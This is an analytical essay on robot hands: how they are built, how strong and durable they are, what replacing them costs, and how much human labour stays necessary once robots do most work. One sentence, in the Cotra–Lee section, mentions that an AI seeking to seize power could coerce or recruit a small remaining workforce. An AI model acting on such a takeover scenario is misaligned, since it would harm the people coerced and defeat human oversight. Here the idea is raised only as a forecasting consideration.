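**Tendons** let designers move the motors out of the hand and into the forearm, where most of the muscles that bend human fingers are. Robonaut 2, a humanoid built by NASA, had all 16 finger motors for each hand in the forearm and pulled the fingers with braided cords. According to patent analyses that Pei cites, the third version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, uses 25 forearm motors to drive a hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

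This makes the fingers light and leaves room for bigger motors. But tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so the same turn of the motor doesn't always bend the finger by the same amount. They also run close to the joints, so a tendon has to pull several times harder than the fingertip presses. Software can compensate for part of the friction. In one experiment in Pei's survey, a neural network that predicted the tendon forces improved the accuracy of fingertip movements by 50%.

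Rigid links are a sturdier way to connect a motor to several joints. Hands with links are stiff, durable and cheap, and most early humanoids in commercial use have them. They usually have six motors for eleven or twelve joints. Joints that share a motor can't move separately, so the hand grips well but has trouble turning an object between its fingers.

Hydraulic hands push liquid through thin hoses, which produces large forces in a small space without a gearbox in each finger. Sanctuary AI's hand has 21 degrees of freedom and has turned a cube using only its fingertips. Another hydraulic design in Pei's survey presses with 34 newtons, almost three times as hard as Wang and colleagues' hand, and returns to the same position to within 0.03 millimetres. But the robot needs a pump, valves and seals, and a leak can stop the hand or spoil the product it is handling.

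**Low gear ratios** reduce the inertia directly. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) is built for fast movements and uses ratios of 10 or less in its large joints. Its designers ignored how well the motors shed heat because they expected the robot to work in short bursts. Designers of a robot that works factory shifts could not ignore heat. Pei says the main drawbacks of putting a motor at each finger joint are heat, limited force and the cost of 16 to 20 small motors.

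Springs can make a robot hand faster. The German Aerospace Center's Awiwi hand stored energy in elastic tendons and moved its fingers at about 3,500 degrees a second, more than five times as fast as its motors could alone. It also survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer. Its designer argued that such a hand could learn by trial and error without constant expensive breakages. However, opposing springs need extra motors to tighten and loosen them, and these motors take up space.

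None of these designs is best at everything, and new products increasingly combine them. For example, tendons may bend the fingers while small motors in the palm spread them apart. An AI engineer could search these combinations faster than people do, but every hand in this comparison would still have to fit motors, tendons or hoses into roughly the space of a human hand and forearm.

### How robot hands compare with human ones

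Brian Potter, who writes about industrial technology in the newsletter *Construction Physics*, compared the strength of human and robot hands in 2025. In a passage that Inference Magazine quotes, he estimates that an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, and a strong man more than 100 kilograms with both. He gives a payload of 9 kilograms for Robonaut 2 and 4 kilograms for the Shadow hand, which its maker called the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world.

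Newer hands are stronger, lighter or cheaper. The table combines Potter's figures with specifications from Pei, from Wang and colleagues, and from *MIDAS Hand* (2026). The weight given for the human hand is approximate.

| Hand | Independently driven joints | Weight | Strength | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | More than 20 | About 0.45 kg without the forearm | Lifts 20 kg or more | – |
| Robonaut 2 | 12 | – | Lifts over 9 kg | – |
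| Shadow | 20 | 4.3 kg | Lifts 4 kg | Over $100,000 |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | 1.3 kg | – | About $50,000 |
| Wuji | 20 | Under 0.6 kg | – | About $16,000 |
| Recent hand with a motor at each joint | 20 | – | Maker's rating of 30 kg | – |
| Aero Hand Open | 7 | 0.37 kg | 12 newtons per fingertip | $314 in parts |

The 30-kilogram hand is the most important entry because, if its rating is right, Potter's comparison is out of date and robot hands can already lift more than an average man lifts with one hand. But makers don't measure payload in a standard way. A hand can carry much more with its fingers hooked under a handle than it can by squeezing a smooth box, and the rating doesn't show how long the motors can hold the load before they overheat.

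Fingertip force is a better guide to how well a hand can work with tools. A man can press with roughly 50 newtons using one finger, compared with about 22 newtons for Robonaut 2, 34 for the hydraulic hand and 12 for the Aero Hand Open. A robot may therefore be too weak to press a stiff electrical connector into place with one fingertip, although it could push with its palm or use a tool.

Weights are harder to compare because the human figure leaves out the forearm muscles, while some robot hands have all their motors in the palm and others include a heavy base. A heavier hand also reduces how much the arm can lift. A Sharpa hand would use up about a quarter of the capacity of a humanoid arm that can lift 5 kilograms.

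The number of joints is no longer the main limit on robot hands. Several recent hands have 20 to 22 independently driven joints, close to the human number. The electronics company Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom held objects securely 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Extra joints beyond 23 helped little. Xiaomi has an interest in this result because it makes such a hand, but other evidence also suggests that more joints are not the main need. The $314 Aero Hand Open, with only seven motors, can form all 33 grips in a standard catalogue of human grasps.

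Robot hands can form a grip more easily than they can use it at speed. The Aero Hand Open takes about 0.8 seconds to open and close once, while a person can do this several times a second. The Awiwi hand is faster, which shows that slow fingers are a choice of design and price. Slow fingers also matter little in jobs where moving the arm takes most of the time.

Precision varies more between hands than strength does. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly closed their robot hand to the same posture, the length of pulled-in cable varied by up to 3 millimetres, or about 19 degrees of turning on the motor's 9-millimetre-radius spool. That is far too much to thread a needle blindly, though they consider it comfortably small next to a full stroke of 44 millimetres. The hydraulic hand's 0.03 millimetres is a hundred times smaller, though the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

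A controller that monitors the result can correct some of a robot hand's imprecision, as the H1 humanoid's pilots could, but only if the joints respond to small commands. Play between gear teeth and friction in the tendons interfere with this, because the motor can turn slightly without moving the fingertip. Better control can solve part of the precision problem, but it can't increase a motor's maximum force.

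According to their specifications, different robot hands match the human hand in lifting strength, number of joints or weight. No hand in the table has been shown to match it in all three while also being gentle and quick.

### How long the hands last

To do manual work, a robot hand must be durable as well as capable, and some hands break after little use. Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026) quotes a manager at a Chinese robot company who said that its robot hands, made by Inspire Robots, broke after about 50 lifts of 5 kilograms. The hands cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a pair. Inspire replied that this was an extreme case and that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in load tests.

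Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse company Geek+, gave Yicai more typical figures. A warehouse robot has to grasp something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, and the leading manufacturers' hands, which have few independent joints, last 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. At that rate a hand would wear out in one to two months, and Dong expects it to fail after about one.

More complicated hands may last no longer. Zhang Zhengtao, the chairman of a Chinese hand maker, said in National Business Daily's *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (2026) that hands with many joints and touch sensors cost 100,000 to several hundred thousand yuan and last a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial use. Zhang was promoting a hand with quickly replaceable tendons, so he had reason to stress the problem, but his estimate is close to Dong's.

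Published endurance tests are short by comparison. The last column of this table converts each result into days of Dong's warehouse work, at 9,000 grasps a day.

| Hand | Result | Equivalent warehouse days |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 2,250 grasps of a soft object without failure | A quarter of a day |
| Print-N-Grip | 10,000 grasps of a drill handle, with worn pads | 1 |
| Figure 02 | More than 90,000 car parts loaded | 10 |
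| Wuji | More than 300,000 grasps, according to its maker | 33 |
| Aero Hand Open | More than 400,000 closures without cable failure | 44 |

These are mostly minimum lifetimes. *ORCA* (2025) reports a test that ended after two and a half hours because the researchers thought they had made their point, and Pei reports that the same hand completed 10,000 cycles in a row. The hand in *Print-N-Grip* (2024), a disposable one 3D-printed in a single piece, was still undamaged apart from its pads.

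But the tests are also less demanding than real work. The Aero Hand Open opened and closed for over 90 hours, apparently without holding anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that cable wear is not a practical limit, which is reasonable for a laboratory hand that spends a few weeks learning new skills. In a warehouse, a hand working 20 hours a day would reach 90 hours in less than five days, although it would close fewer times than in the test.

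Larger fingers can last longer. In *TriFinger* (2020), researchers ran single fingers of a three-fingered research robot day and night, moving fast without touching anything. A plastic shell broke after 72 days and a belt after 79, and the researchers later strengthened the shell. Two related robots ran for a week without breaking while their fingers bumped into each other and into objects. These fingers are easier to build sturdily because they don't have to fit on a human-sized hand. Fast Company reports that human-sized fingers tend to wear faster than a humanoid's larger joints.

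### Wear in factories

The best account of a humanoid's wear in real work comes from its manufacturer, Figure. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month project at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. It worked ten-hour weekday shifts for more than 1,250 hours in total, or about six months of such shifts for one robot.

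The forearm failed more than any other part. Figure blames heat and the difficulty of fitting three wrist movements into so small a space. For the next model, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables that connected the wrist motors to the main computer. So at least some of the failures came from wiring and electronics, which engineers could redesign with existing technology.

Figure says hardware failures were minimal but doesn't say how many there were or how many forearms it replaced. The workload was also light for a hand. Handling 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours means one part every 50 seconds, and a robot with Dong's warehouse job would make 90,000 grasps in ten days. BMW was satisfied enough to continue, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026).

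Tesla has had more trouble. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a September report by The Information that describes fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that could not maintain quality. Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, mostly for its own tests and data collection. The version it intends to sell still had to pass stricter durability tests.

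The report relied on unnamed sources, but Tesla confirmed the main problem a month later. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on an earnings call in October that the company still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that an engineer on the call named the hand and the robot's custom gears as difficult areas. Musk agreed about the hand. Its fingers can't heal, yet they have to be soft enough for delicate objects and survive constant rubbing.

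Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027, but his forecasts for Optimus have often been wrong, so the date is weak evidence of how long a durable hand will take. The admission is stronger evidence because it goes against Tesla's interest in selling the robot.

### What a short life costs

The earlier sum for a $20,000 robot assumed that the whole machine lasted 10,000 hours. Suppose instead that the hand wears out first. A robot that works 20 hours a day and makes 10,000 grasps has to make 500 an hour, so a hand with a life of 300,000 grasps lasts 600 hours, or a month. The hourly cost of replacing it is simply its price divided by the hours it lasts:

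| Price of one hand | Lasts one month | Lasts three months | Lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 (half of a cheap pair) | $1.17 | $0.39 | $0.05 |
| $6,500 (cheapest hand with 22 driven joints in Pei's survey) | $10.83 | $3.61 | $0.45 |
| $16,000 (Wuji) | $26.67 | $8.89 | $1.11 |
| $50,000 (Sharpa Wave) | $83.33 | $27.78 | $3.47 |

A second hand doesn't change these figures if the two share the work, because each then lasts twice as long.

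This example assumes that the AI and the rest of the robot together cost $4 an hour and that the robot works at half a person's pace. With a $6,500 hand that lasts a month, the work a person does in an hour costs about $30, compared with $20 for the worker. If the hand lasts three months, the cost falls to $15, less than the worker's. With a $50,000 hand, the robot is still far more expensive than the worker if the hand lasts three months, but the cost falls to $15 if it lasts two years.

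The result is just as sensitive to the hand's price, and prices have fallen much faster than lifetimes have grown. A hand with 22 driven joints now sells for about $6,500, while the Shadow hand costs over $100,000. In *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, Wang (2026) attributes the recent decline to competition among Chinese suppliers and notes that hand makers have yet to prove their products reliable and cheap enough for industry.

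Wear depends on the number and force of the grasps rather than on time. A household robot that grasps something 500 times a day would take 600 days to reach the same 300,000 cycles. Water, grease and grit from housework might wear the hand in other ways, but a hand that lasts a month in a warehouse wouldn't necessarily need replacing every month in a home.

The table also leaves out stoppages. A planned replacement that takes 15 minutes a month barely reduces output, but an unexpected failure can hold up everyone else on a production line. That is why the manager quoted by Yicai considered the broken hands excusable at their price but unacceptable in a factory.

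### Grippers, gentler control and repair

Much factory work doesn't need a five-fingered hand. *Useful Robot Dexterity for the Factory*, by the gripper maker Robotiq, explains that simple air-powered grippers remain the most widely used because they are strong, fast, compact, reliable and cheap. Hands that can do more kinds of task usually have less force, speed and repeatability. Dong, whose company doesn't make grippers, told Yicai that two-fingered grippers have essentially no lifetime problem.

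Industrial arms are stronger than people, and the largest can lift more than two tonnes. At BMW, the humanoid Figure 02 loaded the parts and six-jointed industrial arms welded them. If an AI left only the awkward steps to a delicate hand, the hand would make fewer grasps and last longer.

This reply doesn't fully hold for Dong's warehouse, which stocks up to a million kinds of product, because two fingers can't pick up all of them. Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise, which left more room for sturdy motors and cables than five would have. Arms can also change tools automatically, but a warehouse robot that changed its gripper for every item would be much slower.

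Better control could make the same hand last longer. For ball bearings, engineers use the rule that lifetime is inversely proportional to the cube of the load:

lifetime ∝ 1 ÷ load³

By this rule, a grip 20% lighter nearly doubles the life of the bearings. Tendons, gears and rubber follow different rules, but needless squeezing and collisions wear them down too. Robots that can't feel an object often grip it harder than necessary, so inadequate controllers and touch sensors may cause some of today's wear. A clever AI could reduce that wear, but it would still have to use the force needed to lift a heavy box thousands of times a day.

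Designers are also making hands easier to repair. Zhang's company offers a hand whose tendons can be replaced in three minutes at negligible cost. ORCA's joints pop out under a heavy load before they break. Tesla is developing a touch-sensing glove that can be replaced when it wears out, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. Wang and colleagues' hand is mostly printed plastic, and a new finger takes 45 minutes to print.

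Printed parts don't make every repair cheap, because the seven motors account for two thirds of that hand's $314 cost and can't be printed. Even so, replacing the whole hand every 100 hours would add only about $3 an hour. It is unclear whether so cheap a hand is strong and precise enough for the job, and the hands with the best specifications generally cost the most to replace.

An AI that ran a fleet of robots could also plan repairs. It could watch for rising motor current or a growing delay between a motor turning and the finger moving, and have the hand replaced before it failed. A robot could probably swap a worn hand for a new one using existing connectors, since manufacturers can design both sides of the connection for easy handling.

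Rebuilding the worn hand is harder. According to *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026), each Optimus hand reportedly contains more than 100 screws and small components that people still assemble. Companies could throw worn hands away, but someone would still have to assemble the replacements. To maintain itself, a robot workforce would need hands good enough to build more hands. That involves fitting tiny screws and tensioning tendons, the sort of work at which existing robots are least proven.

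## How much human labour remains if robots do almost everything

Building and repairing robot hands may be among the last jobs that need people. If robots did nearly everything else, the share of work left to people would still strongly affect how much could be produced. The same number of people can support five times as much production if they do 1% of a factory's work instead of 5%, though in both cases the factory stops without them.

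### Cotra and Lee on the last few per cent

Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk* most directly addresses whether the human share will reach zero. They discuss self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI systems whose factories, mines, power plants and robots need no human thought or labour to keep running and growing. If a plague killed everyone, the systems would carry on mining quartz and turning it into chips. This is in one way an easier goal than automating all manual work, because robots wouldn't have to nurse people or cut their hair. But it allows no human help at any stage of production.

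Cotra introduced the idea in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), where she called it plausible within five to ten years. In the later debate, she says it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra leans towards the view that weak AI limits humanoid robots more than weak hardware does. She expects robots to develop as language models did, which learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time because companies trained them on very broad material. The demand for AI chips would also give companies a strong reason to automate chip production.

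Her forecast doesn't depend on existing robot hands, so a reader could accept her date and still doubt that today's robots are good enough. Ten years leaves time to build better hands. The forecast also includes a route that doesn't need humanoids, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Lee thinks robot hands are far from matching human ones, and he worries at least as much about reliability and the cost of repairs. He argues largely from history. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's software handled 99% of driving situations correctly a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Even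 if a prototype matched a person in every way, Lee would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

The Starship example supports Lee's dates better than it supports his view of hardware. Lee says the robot worked fine and needed no major breakthrough, so the example shows that useful machines can spread slowly for reasons other than inadequate hardware.

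For most jobs, Lee expects a cheap, specialised machine to do most of the work while a person carries parts to it, unloads it or fixes it. Such machines might eventually do 95% to 99% of a job, and companies would hire people for the rest. He also suspects that much factory knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks restarting production could take decades. Cotra replies that by then companies will have trained AI on those jobs, or AI will be able to work them out by trial and error. Both would be improvements in the AI's intelligence and wouldn't require new robot hands.

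Although Lee and Cotra give different dates, they disagree mostly about the last few per cent of the work. Lee concedes that many cheap, reliable robots with "crappy hands" could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Both would watch how many humanoids there are and how capable they become. Cotra would also graph how fast robot hands improve and map which steps in the AI supply chain still need people.

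### The arithmetic of a small remainder

Suppose a product takes 100 minutes of human labour, and robots take over 95 of them. The same people can now make 20 times as many. If *s* is the share of the original labour that robots can't do, then:

greatest possible rise in output per hour of human labour = 1/*s*

This is generous to the robots because it assumes that they need no human attention. Let *m* be the time people spend supervising and repairing robots for each hour of human work the robots replace. The limit becomes:

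1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

| Share robots can't do | No attention needed | 36 seconds per hour replaced | 3 minutes per hour replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 9 times | 7 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 17 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 50 times | 17 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 91 times | 20 times |

If robots needed three minutes of human attention for every hour of labour they replaced, we would lose most of the benefit of automating the last few per cent of work. One person supervising fifty robots that work at full human pace, roughly the best case at Telexistence, spends a little over one minute per hour of labour replaced. Frequent breakdowns could therefore limit output as much as robots' inability to do certain tasks, which is a good reason to take Lee's worry about repairs seriously.

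Both formulas assume that the tasks can't replace one another. For example, installing extra seats in a car doesn't make up for missing wiring. This assumption is usually reasonable for a single product, but less so for the whole economy, because buyers can switch from goods that need human work to goods that don't.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth, even if everything else becomes nearly free. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models with this result, and one in which growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the same reasoning to physical work. In its model, human labour is still needed even with unlimited computing power if there is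 one essential physical task that machines can't do at any price.

But *s* may not stay fixed. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one case in which the automated share of the economy keeps rising towards 100%. This requires machines to improve at the next task to be automated as quickly as at the tasks they already perform. More data could achieve that where control is the obstacle, but not where a gripper is too weak or too wide.

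Engineers can also reduce the human share by changing the work. Suppose three of the five remaining minutes are spent plugging in a floppy cable and two laying a soft mat. If a robot can plug in a stiffer cable with a bigger plug, two minutes remain and the limit rises from 20 times to 50. If the product also turns out not to need the mat, no human labour remains.

### Tesla's 2018 production line

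In early 2018, Tesla was struggling to increase production of its Model 3 car, and Elon Musk told investors that the company had automated some silly things. One machine placed fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. According to the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), this "fluffer bot" often failed to pick up a mat or put it in a random place, and the line kept stopping. Tesla then tested a car without the mat, found that the cabin was no noisier, and concluded that the part was unnecessary.

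While the machine was in use, it needed engineers on call day and night. Musk said the engineers cost far more than paying people to place the mats by hand.

Musk loosely blamed the hardware when he said that human hands are much better at picking up fluff. But putting a mat in a random place also sounds like a failure of vision or control. A trial with a person steering the same machine could have distinguished hardware problems from vision and control problems. On the same call, Tesla's engineering chief, Doug Field, said that software had greatly sped up other parts of the line, often without new hardware.

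Tesla has since pushed redesign much further. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Tesla’s Cybercab rewrites the DfM rulebook* describes a two-seat driverless taxi with about half as many parts as the Model 3. Its panels are coloured in the mould, so the factory needs no paint shop. Operators of driverless taxis otherwise hire people to close doors that passengers leave open, so the Cybercab has powered doors. A small motor does a job that might have seemed to need a robot with arms. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla shares first video of Cybercab's unboxed manufacturing process* that Tesla also assembles large sections of the car in parallel, which the company says halves the size of the line.

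None of these figures gives the human hours in a Cybercab, and *s* alone could mislead. Robots already do much of the painting in car factories, so removing the paint shop could raise the human *share* of the remaining work even as the total falls. The number of human hours per car limits production, regardless of how many robot hours each car takes.

Redesign also slows production at first. Musk warned in January that the more new parts and steps a product has, the longer its production takes to speed up, and that almost everything in the Cybercab and the Optimus humanoid is new (Fortune, 2026).

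### Wiring harnesses

A wiring harness is the bundle of wires and connectors that carries power and data around a car. Ingo Busche, who works on harness design at Audi, estimates that automation reaches at most about 10% in large parts of harness production and assembly, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*. The work is hard to automate because wires change shape when a machine picks them up, the connectors are small, and there are many variants.

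Precision doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to automating wire harness assembly. In a project by Nissan and the University of Tennessee, a robot repeatedly pushed a terminal 1.6 millimetres wide into an opening of 1.8 millimetres. The job gets much harder as wires fill the connector and leave less room to work. Boming Zhu, whose company makes harness machinery, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *The wiring problem automotive manufacturers can't ignore* that branching and routing are among the hardest steps to automate. People straighten and untangle the wires as they work, while also noticing and correcting mistakes. This suggests that the main obstacles are perception and control, although a crowded connector may also need slimmer fingers than a robot has.

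Audi and its partners got around the difficulty by designing the harness, the process and the machines together, so that robots could easily reach the connectors and the wires followed more predictable routes. On a demonstration line for a centre-console harness, about 90% of the production and assembly was automatic. The equipment was fairly conventional. *Next2OEM Project Explores Automated Wire Harness Production* (Weber, 2026) lists wire-processing machines, an ultrasonic welder, a camera inspection unit and a six-jointed arm that applied tape and clips.

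If those percentages refer to working time, human labour fell from 90 minutes in every 100 to 10, and an hour of it would produce nine times as many harnesses without the need for a better robot hand.

But Audi chose a favourable case, a small harness with only 85 entries in its parts list. In Komax's *Complete automation requires a revolution*, Busche says automating today's customer-specific harnesses, such as the one for a car's interior, is hardly possible at the moment. People still do most of the final assembly of a complete harness.

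Newer cars may make the job easier. BMW's Neue Klasse models use 600 metres less wiring and divide the harness into sections. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026* gives an example at Volkswagen where replacing several connectors with a modular one cut manufacturing time to 18% of its previous level. That saves labour even if people do all the remaining work. Fixtures can be simpler too. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Automating complex assembly processes*, the students on the Nissan project found that two pegs instead of 15 could guide every wire route.

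### Cloth

Sewing machines have long made fast, accurate stitches, but people still pick up the cloth, smooth it, turn it over and line it up. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that this is hard for a robot because too much force distorts the fabric and too little doesn't lift it.

The Chinese company Aitu began selling a robot for this work in October. By the company's figures, seven of the robots, together with automatic cutting and delivery, reduced the workforce on one shirt line from 40 people to 12 (易, 2026, *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人*). The line can make 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day. People still supply 30% of the original labour, so output per worker rises to 3.3 times its earlier level, well short of 20 times.

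Control seems to have been the main obstacle here. Aitu's robots have simple grippers with two or three fingers. Lou Lingtong, a manager there, says in 都市快报's *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了* (2026) that other companies could build the same hardware or better, but lack data from real sewing lines. Aitu once bought a pair of dexterous hands from a leading brand to play rock, paper, scissors with visitors at a trade fair, but they broke within a day.

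The robots reached 18% to 19% of a person's efficiency in a 2025 demonstration and now reach 50% to 70%, according to 经济观察报's *时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (2026). Some of the remaining gap comes from the workflow, in which the robot waits for one piece to be sewn before it fetches the next. The factory makes the job easier by marking the cloth with two red dots that show the robot where to place it.

Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, says in 浙江日报's *巧手机器人齐上阵* (2026) that one robot running around the clock produces as much as two or three workers. At 50% to 70% of human speed, it would do 12 to 17 hours of a person's work a day, about two eight-hour shifts, so three workers looks optimistic. The robot costs 308,000 yuan (about $43,000), roughly five years of a factory worker's wages. If it replaces two workers, it pays for itself in two and a half years, ignoring repairs. Aitu calculates one and a half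 to two years.

The robots grasp ordinary fabrics successfully 93% to 99% of the time, but they have trouble with mesh and with sewing three-dimensional shapes. More than 70% of the steps in making clothes are relatively simple, such as sewing cuffs, and robots have started with those. About 10% are the hardest kind, such as attaching zips. Zhang expects machines to do the great majority of steps in about ten years, while Lou says that a clothing factory can't run entirely without people. If people did only the hardest 10% of steps, and those took 10% of the total working time, output per worker could rise tenfold.

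Others have changed the fabric or the way pieces are joined. Nearly a decade ago, the inventor of Sewbo had an ordinary industrial arm sew a T-shirt by temporarily stiffening the fabric, according to Hackster's *Watch a Robot Sew a T-Shirt*. The American company CreateMe has replaced stitching with glue and redesigned garment production around robots, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Inside Denim's *Partnership to advance automation in apparel making* (2026) reports that CreateMe's first commercial customer planned to make about 50,000 T-shirts a year from this autumn. The Chinese shirt line could make that many in 50 days, so glued clothing is still unproven on a large scale.

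### Where redesign doesn't reach

Manufacturers can redesign a car or a shirt before they make it, but much manual work deals with things that already exist. Lee's examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling through tight spaces to connect them. Owners could replace old cables and buildings with robot-friendly ones, but only gradually.

These jobs are also scattered. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. If the mine used to employ 20 people for 40 hours a week each, 1% of their 800 hours is eight hours. But if the robots can get stuck at any time and someone has to be there to free them, covering all 168 hours of the week takes 21% of the old labour. Output per human hour can then rise only about fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

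A travelling repair crew would reduce that figure wherever the work can wait. Remote human operators could also help, but only when the problem is the AI's control rather than the robot's hardware.

### People directed by AI

People directed by AI could do the remaining work until robots can, even if better robot hands take much longer to develop than better AI. Lee describes a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a competitive cost. Forethought also expects such a stage, and predicts that people will gradually keep only the tasks at which they have a strong comparative advantage.

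The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a faster version. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, superintelligent AI would convert car factories to make robots and direct today's best robots to weld and screw the parts together. Unskilled workers might do this work with coaching as an intermediate step.

The ultrasound trial is some evidence that remote guidance works, since guiding a person took about as long as steering a robot arm. But the guides were human, and holding a probe against a dummy is fairly easy to explain.

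AI guidance could also raise the limit on output. Forethought guesses that it would double each worker's productivity. If that held for the last 5% of the work, output per human hour could rise 40-fold instead of 20-fold. The gain might well be smaller, because the remaining tasks would tend to depend on manual skill. An AI can tell a novice how tight the tendon in a robot hand should be, but the novice still needs practice to get it right.

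Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many people would still be needed in an economy where robots do almost everything. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, but she thinks a few thousand working alongside millions of robots might be enough in future, or roughly one person per thousand robots. Lee thinks tens of millions would be needed. About 3.5 billion people have jobs worldwide, so 1% of today's work would occupy 35 million of them, which is in line with his guess. The estimates differ partly because Lee counts the many products of a modern civilisation, while Cotra counts only what the AI systems need.

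Cotra wants to track how many human workers are still needed because an AI trying to seize power could more easily coerce or recruit a few thousand people than tens of millions. Lee hopes people would refuse to work under such close direction. But many already follow detailed instructions for a wage, and the last jobs that robots couldn't do would probably pay well, since so much production would depend on them.

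## How long better hands and sensors would take to develop

If some jobs need a tougher hand or more sensitive skin than anyone can build today, a human-level AI could start designing one at once. But nobody could be sure that a new hand would last three years until one had done three years' worth of gripping. The delay depends on how much of the development is thinking and how much is building and testing hardware.

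### Why good designs may not be enough

Inference Magazine argues that building and testing hardware would limit the speed of development. AI could propose a material for a touch-sensitive skin and work out how to space the sensors, allowing for wiring, flexibility and cost. But someone would still have to make the skin and use it hard for a month to find out whether it survives. The models that predict how materials behave also need experimental training data. Very good AI would therefore reduce the number of prototypes needed, but not to zero.

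The article's main question is how good physics simulations can get. If a simulation could find the best arrangement of magnets for a robot's shoulder, taking account of weight, durability and ease of manufacture, hardware research would only require thinking and could go as fast as AI does. The magazine doubts this, though it doesn't estimate how many years the research would take.

In a comment under the article, the blogger Dynomight describes a related delay, in which superintelligent AI arrives when there are too few robots and their hardware isn't good enough to replace people at most tasks, however well the AI programs them. People therefore have to build the factories and do the laboratory work for the next robots. Those better robots speed up research, energy production and factory building, which leads to even better robots, until the cycle runs without people.

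A simple sum shows what this picture implies. If the first generation of robots takes *T* years to develop and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, then:

total time = *T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the first generation takes two years and *r* is 0.5, the whole process takes four years, and people do most of the physical work for the first two. If *r* is 0.8, it takes ten years. Nobody has measured *r*. In the formula, later generations eventually take only hours, which is impossible if each needs a long wear test, so a real loop would stop speeding up at some point.

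According to Dynomight, readers of an earlier version objected that AI might find an unforeseen shortcut to powerful robots. Dynomight can't rule that out but thinks the gradual loop is more likely.

### Britain's robot dexterity programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, is trying to supply the missing hardware. Jenny Read, who directs the programme, writes in *Robot Dexterity* (Read, 2024) that she expects AI to do little for dexterity without comparable advances in robot bodies.

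Read also answers the argument from remote control. In what she calls the "Genesis Paradigm", engineers first build a body, and then a pilot or a program brings it to life. This encourages people to conclude that a body is good enough if a pilot can do the task with it. Read objects that the human brain is adaptable enough to work around a bad body, and that giving every robot an equally powerful controller may be an expensive way to solve a problem that a better body would make easy. Animals manage with imprecise bodies and slow nerves, and insects, which have about a million neurons, can handle objects. She wants engineers to develop the body and its controller together, as evolution did.

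This objection is about cost. It assumes that a clever enough controller can do the task with the existing body, and that is enough for the argument from remote control if human-level AI becomes cheap to run. AI pilots are expensive now, but Read's worry depends on computing no longer getting much cheaper, and the lowest cost of an AI pilot fell steeply within months in Leet and colleagues' test.

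ARIA's *Robot Dexterity Call for proposals* (2024) allowed five years for the programme and up to four and a half for each project, with all projects ending by November 2030. Projects would typically face a decision every quarter on whether to continue. ARIA planned to start work on several competing touch sensors and drop the weaker ones early. It also limited the programme to manufacturing, laboratory work and waste handling, and excluded construction, nuclear sites, surgery and care, so even complete success would leave much manual work untested.

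The skins detect touch in three ways. One group's material conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and the group is combining it with sensors for stretch and temperature. The second skin is a continuous conducting sheet. Pressure changes the voltages in the sheet, and software uses them to locate the contact. The electrodes can sit around the edge, so the middle needs no wires that might break. The third skin measures changes in a magnetic field.

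Most of the actuator projects try to produce strong, slow movement without the gears that make robot fingers stiff and heavy to move. techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) describes seven:

| Developer | How it moves | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Sangtera | Electrodes deform tiny liquid droplets, using surface tension | Fitting enough force inside a finger joint |
| Artimus Robotics | Voltage pumps liquid around a soft pouch, which changes shape | Strength and speed in a human-sized robot |
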